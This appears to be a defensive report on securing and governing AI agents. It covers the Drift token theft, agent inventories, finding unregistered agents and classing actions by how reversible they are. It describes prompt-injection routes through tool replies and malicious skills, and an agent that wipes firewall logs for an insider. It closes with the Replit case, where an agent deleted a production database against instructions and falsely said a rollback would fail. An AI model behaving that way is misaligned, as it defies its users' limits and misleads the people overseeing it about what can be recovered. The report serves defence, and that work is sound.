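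The attackers took records of support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities from Salesforce. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that they were looking for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Support records can contain such keys if someone has pasted one into a ticket. On 9 August the attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes that customers had connected to Drift's email feature, according to the security company Wiz.

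None of these accounts describes the chatbot doing anything wrong. The attackers could use the stolen tokens directly, so better instructions or a more capable model would not have stopped them. Google said the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Salesforce's platform. The same theft could have happened through an ordinary program with the same access. The Drift incident is therefore evidence about the risk of connecting a vendor's product to customer data, and it would be misleading to count it as a case of an agent going out of control.

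Customers learned about the problem slowly. Salesloft's notice on 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google warned of the data theft on 26 August, 18 days after the theft began. A customer that relied on its vendor for news would have found out after the attackers had finished. It might have found out sooner by watching its own Salesforce logs for unusually large exports.

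The companies involved revoked tokens, and Salesforce and Salesloft removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every application connected to Drift, which would be hard to do quickly without a list of the connections.

Narrower tokens would have limited the damage. If a chatbot only needs to add new contacts, a token that can add contacts but not read existing records would be of little use to a thief. Short-lived tokens help less than expected here because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

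### Malicious tools and add-ons

An attacker can also publish a harmful tool and wait for a person or agent to adopt it. One method is to give the tool the same name as a legitimate one, or a similar name, which the six agencies call squatting. Attackers have long done this with ordinary software, but agents add new weaknesses. An agent may choose a tool by reading its description, and is more likely to choose one with a persuasive description. The tool's reply then goes back to the model as text, which can contain instructions.

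Reviewing a tool once may not be enough, because some tools load other software while they run. A harmless tool can become harmful when that software changes.

The agencies describe a scenario in which this combines with an ordinary fault. A planning flaw causes a group of agents to keep replanning and passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. One agent then picks a malicious third-party tool. The tool's instructions take over another agent, which the others trust, and the attacker reaches sensitive documents. A reviewer who examined only the planning flaw or only the tool would probably have underestimated the damage.

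The scenario is invented and the guidance names no real incidents, but some have occurred, including the add-ons with hidden instructions that Reid and colleagues report. Staufer and colleagues cite a February 2026 article in the technology publication *The Decoder* about malicious add-ons, known as skills, that turned OpenClaw into a way of delivering malware. The number of organisations such add-ons have reached is much less clear than it is for Drift.

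The agent's own behaviour matters more here than it did in the Drift theft. Hidden instructions work only if the agent follows them, so a model that resists prompt injection offers some protection. That resistance doesn't help if the agent's owner installs an add-on that contains a harmful program. The defence against both kinds of attack is to control which add-ons an agent can use and what the agent can do once it has them.

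### Approved tools and component lists

The six agencies recommend several kinds of list for controlling what enters a system:

- A trusted registry records the agents that may operate and the identity of each one. The system refuses access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and staff regularly compare the registry with what is actually running.
- A second registry covers third-party components. Before adding one, the organisation checks that it comes from a trusted source and is up to date.
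- An allow list names the tools, and the versions of those tools, that agents may use. Somebody has to keep verifying that the listed versions are secure.
- A software bill of materials lists the parts inside a product. If researchers discover a flaw in one part, the buyer can search its lists to see which agents contain it.

These lists should work well against squatting, because an agent limited to approved tools can't pick up an impostor from the web. They would have done much less to prevent the Drift theft, because Drift was a genuine product from a known vendor and any sensible registry would have included it. They would have helped mainly afterwards, when customers needed to find every system Drift connected to.

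Keeping components up to date can also conflict with allowing only versions that somebody has verified. A new version may fix a serious flaw, but the flaw remains until somebody has checked that version. One compromise is to install security fixes quickly and hold new features back for review, which works only if the vendor releases them separately. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer may have no control over which version it uses.

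A conventional bill of materials lists software, so it also misses a vendor's edits to an agent's instructions, which can change the agent's behaviour without changing the software. A list for an agent should therefore include the model and its version, and some record of when the instructions changed. The guidance refers readers to G7 work on extending these lists to AI.

The agencies don't expect lists to be enough, so they also recommend logging which tools an agent uses and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They generally advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. This is considerably stricter than common practice, since even connecting a customer-service agent to customer records goes against it. The advice seems too cautious for an agent that can only read a few fields, but sensible for one with the kind of access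 the procurement agent has in the scenario.

### One model behind many agents

Buying from several vendors doesn't necessarily spread the risk, because their agents may run on the same model. Apart from the leading AI companies and Chinese developers, which use their own models, most developers in the AI Agent Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If a company buys support, sales and recruitment agents from three vendors and all three run on the same model, an outage of that model stops all of them, and a price rise may affect all three contracts. An update that makes the model easier to deceive would weaken every agent that runs on it, including those at other companies.

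A government order can make a model unavailable suddenly, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

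The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms later.

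Businesses certainly lost access to both models, without warning, for up to 19 days. McCann probably overstates the damage in describing Asian and European businesses as locked out of their AI infrastructure for the whole period with no recourse. Anthropic's other models kept working, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for most companies to build important work around it. A company that had moved an agent to Fable 5 could usually have moved it back to the model it had used the week before.

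Evidence of actual losses is missing. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes an executive who warned that the restriction could have far-reaching consequences for European hospitals, banks and energy providers, but this was a prediction. McCann gives no figures for losses either. The withdrawal is good evidence that access can end overnight, but weaker evidence of how much companies lose when it does. Losses would probably be much higher for a model that companies had relied on for a year.

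The order also created a problem for companies whose model remained available. A multinational company might give a foreign employee access to a restricted model through an agent that doesn't check users' nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

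A second model is the obvious precaution against an outage, but a buyer can't always arrange one. Only nine of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let customers choose among model providers. If the vendor chooses the model, the buyer depends on the vendor's backup plans. A replacement may also behave differently with the same instructions and tools, so the buyer has to test it in advance to avoid switching to an unapproved agent during an outage.

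Even a backup from another company can fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported disruptions that began at about 6.30 a.m. Pacific time, and they restored service within two to three hours (Kelly, 2026, *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*). A delay of that length is only a nuisance for most office work, but a hospital or a payments company may need a fallback that uses no language model, such as ordinary software or staff who still know how to do the job.

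### When the vendor's agent is safer

These risks don't necessarily mean that a company should build its own agents. Most in-house agents also run on a vendor's model, so building one removes little of the dependence on vendors. It does let the company read the agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide when to change them. But the company then has to do the security work that a vendor would otherwise do, and a specialist vendor may do it much better.

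The largest vendors put far more effort into testing than almost any buyer could. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private companies together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was the only product in the AI Agent Index with public information on all eight safety items. Of the 30 agents in the index, 18 had a programme through which outside researchers could report flaws. A company with one in-house agent is unlikely to get as much help from outside researchers.

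Some of this testing takes less work when agents share models. Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on a few models when most agents use them, and that fixing one model can benefit every agent that runs on it.

But the vendor tests for its own purposes. The work on Fable 5's safeguards aimed mainly to stop people from using the model for things like cyberattacks, which is different from making sure it follows a particular company's refund policy. That work also missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch. And careful testing by a model's developer doesn't carry over to a small vendor that adds its own tools and instructions.

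Security has a similar trade-off. As an invented example, suppose 700 companies each run their own chatbot, and each has a 5% chance per year of having its access tokens stolen. On average, 35 of them will suffer a theft each year. If they all use one specialist vendor with a 1% chance per year of a theft that exposes every customer, the average falls to seven, and each company's risk is a fifth of what it was. In most years no company is affected, but about once in a century all 700 are, and they then compete for the same investigators while their suppliers and customers deal with the same attack. A vendor that holds keys to 700 companies will also attract more determined attackers than any one of them would.

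For an individual buyer, the comparison therefore depends on how good the vendor's security is, and vendors publish too little for outsiders to judge that. The buyer can more easily rely on its knowledge of its own business, such as which records are sensitive, which payments need approval and which work can't stop for three hours. It can use that knowledge to set the agent's permissions, whoever built the agent.

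## What should an inventory of agents record?

An organisation can limit an agent's permissions only if it knows the agent exists. An inventory is a maintained record of the agents in use and their owners, permissions, vendors and connections. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), finding agents has to come first because the other controls work only if the agent takes part in them. An identity check works only when an agent logs in, and an approval rule works only when it asks for permission.

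### Why a list of approved products is not enough

Many companies already keep a list of approved software and vendors, but people can build many agents with one approved product. Suppose an analyst writes a short Python script that sends customers' complaints to a language model and lets the model run commands on the analyst's laptop. Python and the model's vendor are both on the approved list, but the script is a new agent that nobody has reviewed.

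Agents can also start other agents, and vendors can add them to existing software through updates. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, asked IT and security staff where unknown agents turned up. The most common answers were internal automation and scripting (51%), platforms for building on language models (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-created workflows (40%). Purchasing records might cover the online software, but probably not the agent inside it.

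Developers' machines are a particular gap in inventories. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments. About half the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents access to a tool or data source, and some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

### What an entry should contain

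Nearly all the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a registry that shows which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. These details are enough to find the right person to call, but not to work out what an agent could do or how to stop it. The entry below is for an invented refund agent at an online furniture shop.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
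| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier and status | Which agent is this, and is it running? | refund-01, active since 3 March 2026, up to 20 copies at once |
| Owner | Who answers for it? | Maria Lind, head of customer service (deputy: Tom Okoro) |
| Purpose | What should it do, and what should it leave alone? | Decides refunds of up to €200 on orders less than 60 days old; leaves suspected fraud to staff |
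| Vendor and model version | Who can change it, and what is running now? | Vendor A, on Model X 4.2 since 20 November 2026 |
| Tools and permissions | What can it do? | Read orders, pay refunds of up to €200, email customers |
| Data reached | What could it leak? | Names, addresses, order histories and photos; no card numbers |
| Connections | Which agents can call it, and which can it call? | The triage agent and customers' own agents call it; it calls the photo-checking agent; the returns-report agent reads its log |
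| Most serious irreversible action | What is the worst thing it can do that nobody can undo? | Pay refunds that customers then spend, up to €5,000 a day in total |
| Last test | When did someone test it, and on which version? | 12 November 2026, with 200 past cases, on Model X 4.1 |
| How to stop it | Who can stop it, and what happens to its work? | The on-call engineer cancels its payment key, then switches it off in Vendor A's console; staff take over the requests |

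Comparing two lines of this entry shows that nobody has tested the agent in its current form. The last test used version 4.1 of the model, and the vendor moved to 4.2 eight days later.

The daily cap shows how much the shop could lose. If the agent starts approving every request on Saturday morning and nobody notices until Monday, the loss could reach €10,000, even though no single refund exceeds €200.

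The order of the steps for stopping the agent also matters. The shop controls the payment key, so the engineer can cancel it even if the vendor's console is down. But the agent could still email customers promising refunds, so the engineer has to switch the agent off as well.

Keeping entries up to date takes a lot of work. If a company has 2,000 agents and spends half an hour reviewing each one every quarter, it spends 4,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Software can fill in the model version, permissions and most recent activity where the vendor makes them available, so people can concentrate on the agent's purpose, its owner and the worst action it could take. A shorter entry seems reasonable for an agent that can only read public information.

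### How an inventory differs from a bill of materials

Unlike a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, an agent inventory describes how an organisation uses the product. Two shops that buy the same refund agent can receive identical bills of materials even if one lets the agent pay up to €200 and the other up to €20,000.

The two records work best together. Once the bills of materials show which products contain a flawed component, the inventory shows which agents run on those products, what they can do and whom to call.

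### Why the connections matter

An entry describes one agent, but a fault can spread to others. Suppose the furniture shop has six agents.

| Agent | Vendor | Model | Which agent uses its output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | A | X | Refund |
| Photo checking | B | X | Refund |
| Refund | A | X | Returns report |
| Returns report | Built by the shop | Y | Purchasing |
| Purchasing | C | Y | None |
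| Recruitment | D | X | None |

Vendor B releases a faulty update, and the photo-checking agent starts reporting damage in pictures of undamaged chairs. Searching the inventory for Vendor B finds only that agent. But the refund agent pays customers based on the photo-checking agent's findings, the returns report shows a surge in broken chairs, and the purchasing agent cancels the next order from the manufacturer. The fault can therefore affect four of the six agents.

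To trace a failure, someone lists the agents that use the failed product directly, adds every agent that uses their output, and repeats the second step until no new agents appear. If Model X fails, four agents from three vendors are affected directly. The returns report and purchasing rely on those agents' output, directly or through another agent, so all six are at risk. The same method works for tools. If the payment service fails, it affects the refund agent first, then the returns report and purchasing.

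This method finds agents that a failure could affect, but a check between two agents may stop the error from spreading. Outages can also spread in the opposite direction, because requests pile up at the triage agent when the refund agent stops. In the photo example, the shop should probably pause purchasing first, since a cancelled order may be harder to restore than a delayed refund is to issue.

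The map needs to include shared data as well as messages. The returns-report agent exchanges no messages with the refund agent, but it reads the refund agent's log and can pick up errors from it. Reid and colleagues suggest building a graph of how information actually flows between agents, which a company can compare with its inventory. Traffic between two agents with no recorded connection needs an explanation, and a permitted connection that no agent uses may be worth removing.

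APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, expects companies to map their suppliers' suppliers too. In the example, this means recording who makes Model X as well as who sells the agents. APRA found that these dependencies were often hard to see when AI was built into other software.

A company can also limit what its agents connect to, so that it has fewer connections to trace. IMDA describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents in the software it buys to the vendor's own ecosystem by default. This gives up some automation across products.

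### Identifiers and owners

If 20 copies of the refund agent share one account, the payment log can't show which copy made a mistake. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend a separate identifier for each running copy. IMDA adds that an agent should be able to prove its identity cryptographically, and that a central system should issue and track all identities.

The identifier also needs to lead to a person. Reid and colleagues describe three ways in which this link fails:

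- Several people or agents share an account.
- An agent serves many people, but the log doesn't record whom it was serving for each task.
- The agent has its own identifier, but nobody has connected it to an owner.

IMDA allows an agent's identity to point to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last two are weaker unless the record also names a person, because a supervising agent may have stopped running and a department's name doesn't identify whom to call at night. The owner may also leave the company, so removing an employee's account should trigger a search for the agents they own, and the company should reassign or suspend each one.

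APRA studied a selection of large financial companies in late 2025 and found that their identity and access management systems had not yet adjusted to AI agents.

### Sub-agents and orphans

An agent's inventory entry can state which kinds of sub-agent the agent may start, how many, with what permissions and for how long. Software then logs each sub-agent with its own identifier and its parent's, because nobody can write an entry by hand for one that exists for 40 seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents should delegate only with an expiry time and a record of who granted the authority.

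A sub-agent becomes an orphan if it keeps running after its parent stops. Suppose the refund agent starts a sub-agent at 10:00 to check a batch of receipts, with an access key that expires at 10:30. The refund agent crashes at 10:05. Every five minutes, a separate program compares the running agents with the inventory and the log. At 10:10 it finds that the sub-agent's parent is no longer running, so it cancels the key and shuts the sub-agent down. Without that program, the orphan could have kept using the key until 10:30.

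Reid and colleagues recommend that a parent agent also shut down its sub-agents when it stops. This works for a planned shutdown, but a parent that crashes may not send the shutdown signal. Time limits and a cap on how many sub-agents can run at once are therefore good backups.

Even if a company's systems refuse every agent that isn't in its registry, an unregistered agent may still run on someone's laptop. It can't reach the payment system with its own key, but it could with an employee's login, so the company also has to look for unregistered agents.

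### How to find unregistered agents

No single source of evidence finds every agent.

| Source | What it can find | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access logs | Agents that use their own accounts | Agents that use an employee's login |
| Authorisation records | Outside products that staff have connected to email, files or customer records | Scripts that use a copied key, and what a product does with its access |
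| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Which program made the connection, laptops on other networks, and models that run on the laptop itself |
| Software inventories | Installed products | Home-made scripts, and whether anyone uses the products |
| Scans of laptops | Installed agents and some scripts while they run | Very short-lived agents, and agents in virtual machines or a vendor's cloud |
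| Vendor declarations | Agents inside bought software | Agents that staff build, and features that the vendor leaves out |

Authorisation records would have helped after the Drift theft because they could show which systems a company had connected to Drift, but they would not have revealed the analyst's Python script.

Canale and Soulis built a scanner for Windows laptops and tested it with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating the tests five times on one machine. Some of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins" of agents, meaning they ran the same script and commands but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules that looked only at behaviour mistook every twin for an agent. The scanner also checked which service each program was using. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs.

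This result is evidence against relying on behaviour alone to find unknown AI, as *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes to do using features such as response times. But Canale and Soulis tested only simple rules, and they accept that detailed timing might distinguish agents from ordinary automation.

The scanner detected an intermittently running agent in only about one in three scans. If each hourly scan independently has a one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, all eight scans in a working day will miss it about 4% of the time. They would probably all miss an agent that runs for ten seconds at midnight. Continuous monitoring could catch that agent, but would produce far more data.

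Agents that customers send are harder to identify. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that many browsing agents use ordinary browser software, sometimes from a home internet connection, and don't identify themselves. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers combined request timing, connection details and behaviour on the page to distinguish agents from people and web crawlers with 100% accuracy. They tested six agent frameworks on their own website, so accuracy could be lower on a busy shop's site. Detecting an agent also doesn't show whom it acts for. A deployer can't list every such agent in its inventory, but it can list the services open to them.

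Once a search finds an agent, the company needs to complete its registry entry. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that compares monitoring records with the registry, creates an entry marked "pending review" for any unknown system, and prompts an administrator to assign an owner. This works only for systems that already send monitoring records.

It is less clear what to do about the agent in the meantime. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking without visibility drives people to less visible tools, so their scanner shows the user a notice instead of blocking the agent. APRA, however, criticises companies that rely on policies and after-the-fact detection without technical restrictions. A company can do some of both by informing staff about agents on their laptops and blocking unregistered agents from its payment and customer systems.

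### How common are unknown agents?

The most widely quoted figure, that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's April 2026 release. The online survey, conducted in January, received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the results.

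The headline overstates the result. The 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, but some may have registered or removed them since. A company that never looked would fall into the other 18%, even if it had hundreds of unknown agents. The 41% who had made such discoveries several times are better evidence of a continuing problem.

The release also reports that 68% of respondents were highly confident in their view of their agents, and presents this as a contradiction. At least half of all respondents must have been in both the 82% and the 68%, since the two figures add up to 150%. But some of them may have been confident because they had searched for agents and found them.

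Another Alliance survey that month covered 445 IT and security professionals, according to Zenity, the security company that commissioned it. Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue* (2026) reports that 54% of respondents had between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and that only 5% centralised the adoption of agents. The first figure groups companies with one unsanctioned agent together with companies that have 100. Both surveys suggest that incomplete inventories are common, but neither shows how many agents a typical company is missing.

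### Who asks for an inventory, and does it help?

Financial regulators have gone furthest on AI inventories. In its April 2026 letter, APRA expects an inventory of AI tools and uses, with clear ownership from design to decommissioning. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) included firm-wide AI inventories in its November 2025 draft guidelines, MLex (2025) reported. An industry handbook explains how to build them, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

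MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). They cover AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents (Tan, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, 2026). For other organisations, the advice from IMDA and the cybersecurity agencies is not legally binding.

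No study seems to compare incidents at similar organisations with and without a good inventory. The closest evidence is IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which Canale and Soulis cite. It found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of unsanctioned AI. But those organisations may also have had weaker security in general, so the difference doesn't show how much an inventory would save.

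An inventory also helps only if someone acts on it. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, every employee uses agents and creates one unapproved tool every two months, and every 100 existing tools create ten more each month without human help. If the company retires five of every 100 tools a month, the total keeps growing by more than 5% a month. If it retires 15, the total settles at ten tools per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers for illustration and know of no measurement of how often such tools create others.

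Once a company has found an agent, somebody still has to cancel its keys and move its work elsewhere to retire it. Only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for this. Many companies may therefore gain more at first from shutting down unused agents they already know about than from buying another discovery tool.

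## How does reversibility decide what an agent may do alone?

An inventory can show what each agent is able to do, but the deployer still has to decide which of those actions an agent may take without approval. Reversibility is a good first test. When mistakes are easy to undo, it is usually enough to find them afterwards, but someone has to catch an irreversible one before it happens.

### Four questions about an action

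To judge how reversible an action is, a deployer needs to answer four questions:

- Can anyone undo it?
- Who can undo it?
- How long do they have?
- What does undoing it cost?

Suppose the furniture shop's purchasing agent orders 400 chairs by mistake. The shop can reverse the order only through the manufacturer, within 48 hours and for a €300 fee. An inventory entry that just said "reversible" would leave out these conditions, which the shop needs to know.

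Reversibility is different from likelihood (how often an action goes wrong) and severity (how much harm a mistake does). If an agent lists a €900 sofa at €90, staff can correct the price in a minute. But if 50 customers have already ordered it and the shop honours the price, the shop loses €40,500. If an agent sends a thank-you email to the wrong customer, nobody can undo it, but the mistake does little harm.

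### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA's framework treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, and lists five factors that affect each. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data to outside systems or disrupt them, and text from outside can mislead the agent.

| Factor | Affects | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
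| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Reads only public information | Reads customers' personal data |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can only read a database | Can also change it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the company |
| Access to external systems | Both | Uses an internal knowledge base | Uses the open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
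| Task complexity | Likelihood | Lists the action points from a meeting | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | In-house agent, fully visible | Vendor's agent, partly hidden |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent with a fixed sequence of steps | Several agents that decide when to hand work over |

IMDA considers reversibility for agents that can change data or systems. It notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. Its framework gives no weights for combining reversibility with the other factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently.

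Counting reversibility as part of impact makes sense, but it can hide the effect of time. The shop loses €300 if it notices the mistaken order within 48 hours, but has to pay for 400 chairs if it notices on the third day. The impact depends on how quickly the shop finds its errors, which isn't one of the listed factors.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. This seems right, because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

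### Three classes of action

The answers to the four questions suggest three classes, each with its own usual control. The inventory can record the class next to each permission.

| Class | Examples | Usual control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Self-reversible:** the deployer can undo it alone, with no deadline | Tagging a support ticket; editing a document that keeps its old versions | The agent acts, and software logs what it changed |
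| **Conditionally reversible:** undoing it needs another party or has a deadline | Ordering from a supplier; deleting a file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days | Delay or staging |
| **Irreversible:** nobody can undo it | Emailing a confidential file to a stranger; deleting the only copy of a record | A person approves it first |

The log has to contain the old value as well as the new one. If it records only that an agent changed a customer's address, nobody can restore the previous address from it.

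A delay holds the action inside the deployer's own systems. If the shop keeps each order in a queue for an hour, it can withdraw a mistaken one without asking the manufacturer. But the delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue, for example by flagging any order more than twice the usual size. Staging means trying a change on a copy of the system and checking it before moving it to the live one.

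A deployer can often make an action more reversible instead of adding an approval step. An email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a database can mark records as deleted but keep them for a month. However, holding messages makes customers wait longer for replies, and keeping deleted records may conflict with a legal duty to erase some data promptly.

IMDA describes a similar scheme at Dayos, which builds software for automating office work. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of its work biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to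 handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system, but IMDA's account gives no error rates. The account is therefore better evidence that a company can run such a scheme than that the scheme prevents harm.

Dayos's classification of access requests as fully reversible also looks doubtful, because revoking the permission doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. If the agent wrongly gives a contractor access to salary records, the contractor may copy them before the next audit.

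### The load on the people who approve

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, 3% of them irreversible, and a careful review takes five minutes. Requiring approval for only the 60 irreversible actions takes five hours of review a day, while requiring it for all 2,000 takes about 167 hours, the work of 21 people on eight-hour days.

If the company instead gave each review 30 seconds, approving everything would take under 17 hours, or just over two people's work. But 30 seconds isn't enough to open a contract and compare it with a request, so most reviews would be a formality.

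The definition of "irreversible" therefore matters a great deal. IMDA recommends considering approval for irreversible actions, such as sending communications and making payments. If a company required approval for every email and small refund, the 3% could easily become 30%, and the five hours would become 50.

Too many requests can also cause approval fatigue (IMDA calls it alert fatigue), where reviewers stop reading each request closely. Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable so far. IMDA warns of both but doesn't measure either.

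Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how people respond to automated warnings and advice. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Some overrides were reasonable, since many alerts didn't matter for the patient concerned. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) combined studies of software that advises clinicians and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Treating a patient is different from reviewing a queue of refunds, so the rates may not carry over to agents, but people overseeing agents will probably also dismiss warnings and accept wrong advice.

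IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve requests without reading them or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. If one irreversible action in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers handle 60 a day, they meet a real mistake about once every 17 days, so a month of correct approvals is weak evidence that they are paying attention. The company can measure attention more directly by planting a few deliberately wrong requests each week, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

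IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, stating the risk clearly, and asking for a written reason when the stakes are high. CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, explains complex commands in plain language before an engineer approves them. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it.

One approval can also cover many actions. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, an agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources chooses which records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and the total transfer. The system blocks anything outside those limits. The head of human resources makes one decision a month instead of approving every salary, but an error within the limits can still get through.

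The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. This saves reviewers' time, but copies of one model may all approve the same mistake.

### How reversible actions become permanent

A scheme that classifies each action separately can miss what several actions do together. Suppose an agent is assigned to cut storage costs. On Monday it shortens how long the company keeps backups from 30 days to one. On Tuesday it deletes a customer table that looks unused. Staff could have undone either step on its own, by changing the setting back or by restoring the table from a backup. But by Thursday the last backup containing the table has expired, and the data can't be recovered.

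The remedy is to protect whatever makes undoing possible. An agent that can delete data shouldn't be able to change the backups, and any change to how long the company keeps them should count as irreversible.

Logs need the same protection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Losing the logs may do no immediate damage, but staff need them to find out what else the insider changed. The agencies advise holding every request to delete logs until a person approves it, and keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs.

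**Drafts** can have irreversible effects when another agent acts on them. Suppose the shop's returns-report agent saves a draft at 6:00 saying that a third of the chairs arrive broken. Staff can edit the draft and plan to check it at 9:00, but the purchasing agent reads it at 6:05 and cancels the next order. Correcting the draft at 9:00 doesn't restore the order. Whether a record counts as reversible therefore depends on who reads it and what they do next. Software can prevent this failure by showing the purchasing agent only reports that a person has approved.

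An undo window is useful only if it is longer than the time a company needs to notice a mistake and act on it. If a recycle bin keeps files for 30 days and the finance team notices missing invoices at the end of each quarter, the invoices will often be permanently deleted by then. The company can keep deleted files for longer or check more often. Checking more often can therefore move an action into a class that is easier to reverse, without any change to the agent.

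**Disclosing data** is the clearest case of an irreversible action, because nobody can make a recipient forget what they have read. Some disclosures do less lasting damage than others. A company can replace a leaked password, for example, but not a customer's medical history. Reading a file is easily misclassified as harmless because it changes nothing, but the agent could then disclose the contents through any channel it can write to. The classification should take account of those channels as well as the file.

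### Undoing across organisations

When an action reaches another organisation, the deployer usually needs that organisation's consent to undo it. Reid and colleagues describe this as the limit of the deployer's unilateral reach.

Suppose the mistaken order for 400 chairs leaves the shop at 10:00. The manufacturer's agent accepts it at 10:01 and orders timber from a sawmill at 10:02, and the sawmill starts cutting that afternoon. The manufacturer may still cancel the shop's order the next morning, but somebody now has to pay for the timber. The cost of undoing an order rises as more companies act on it. People might have taken two days to pass these orders along, which would have given the shop time to call. With agents, cancelling may become expensive before a 48-hour cancellation period ends.

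After that, the shop can only compensate for the order with a new transaction, such as returning the chairs. Compensation can recover most of the money, but not the shipping costs or the time. It also doesn't help much if the shop needed the money for something else that week.

The two companies can make the order easier to undo by splitting it into two steps. The shop's agent first reserves the chairs, and the manufacturer does nothing further until it receives a confirmation an hour later. If the shop finds the mistake in that hour, it lets the reservation lapse. Both companies have to agree to this in advance. The shop usually has no such agreement with a stranger's agent on the open web, so it has to check the order before its own agent sends anything.

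### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, which holds an application's live data. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building the application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent told Lemkin that rolling back to an earlier version would not work, but he tried it and reported that it worked.

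The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin could easily have treated the data as lost. A deployer should test in advance whether it can restore a system, rather than rely on an agent's account of what is possible.

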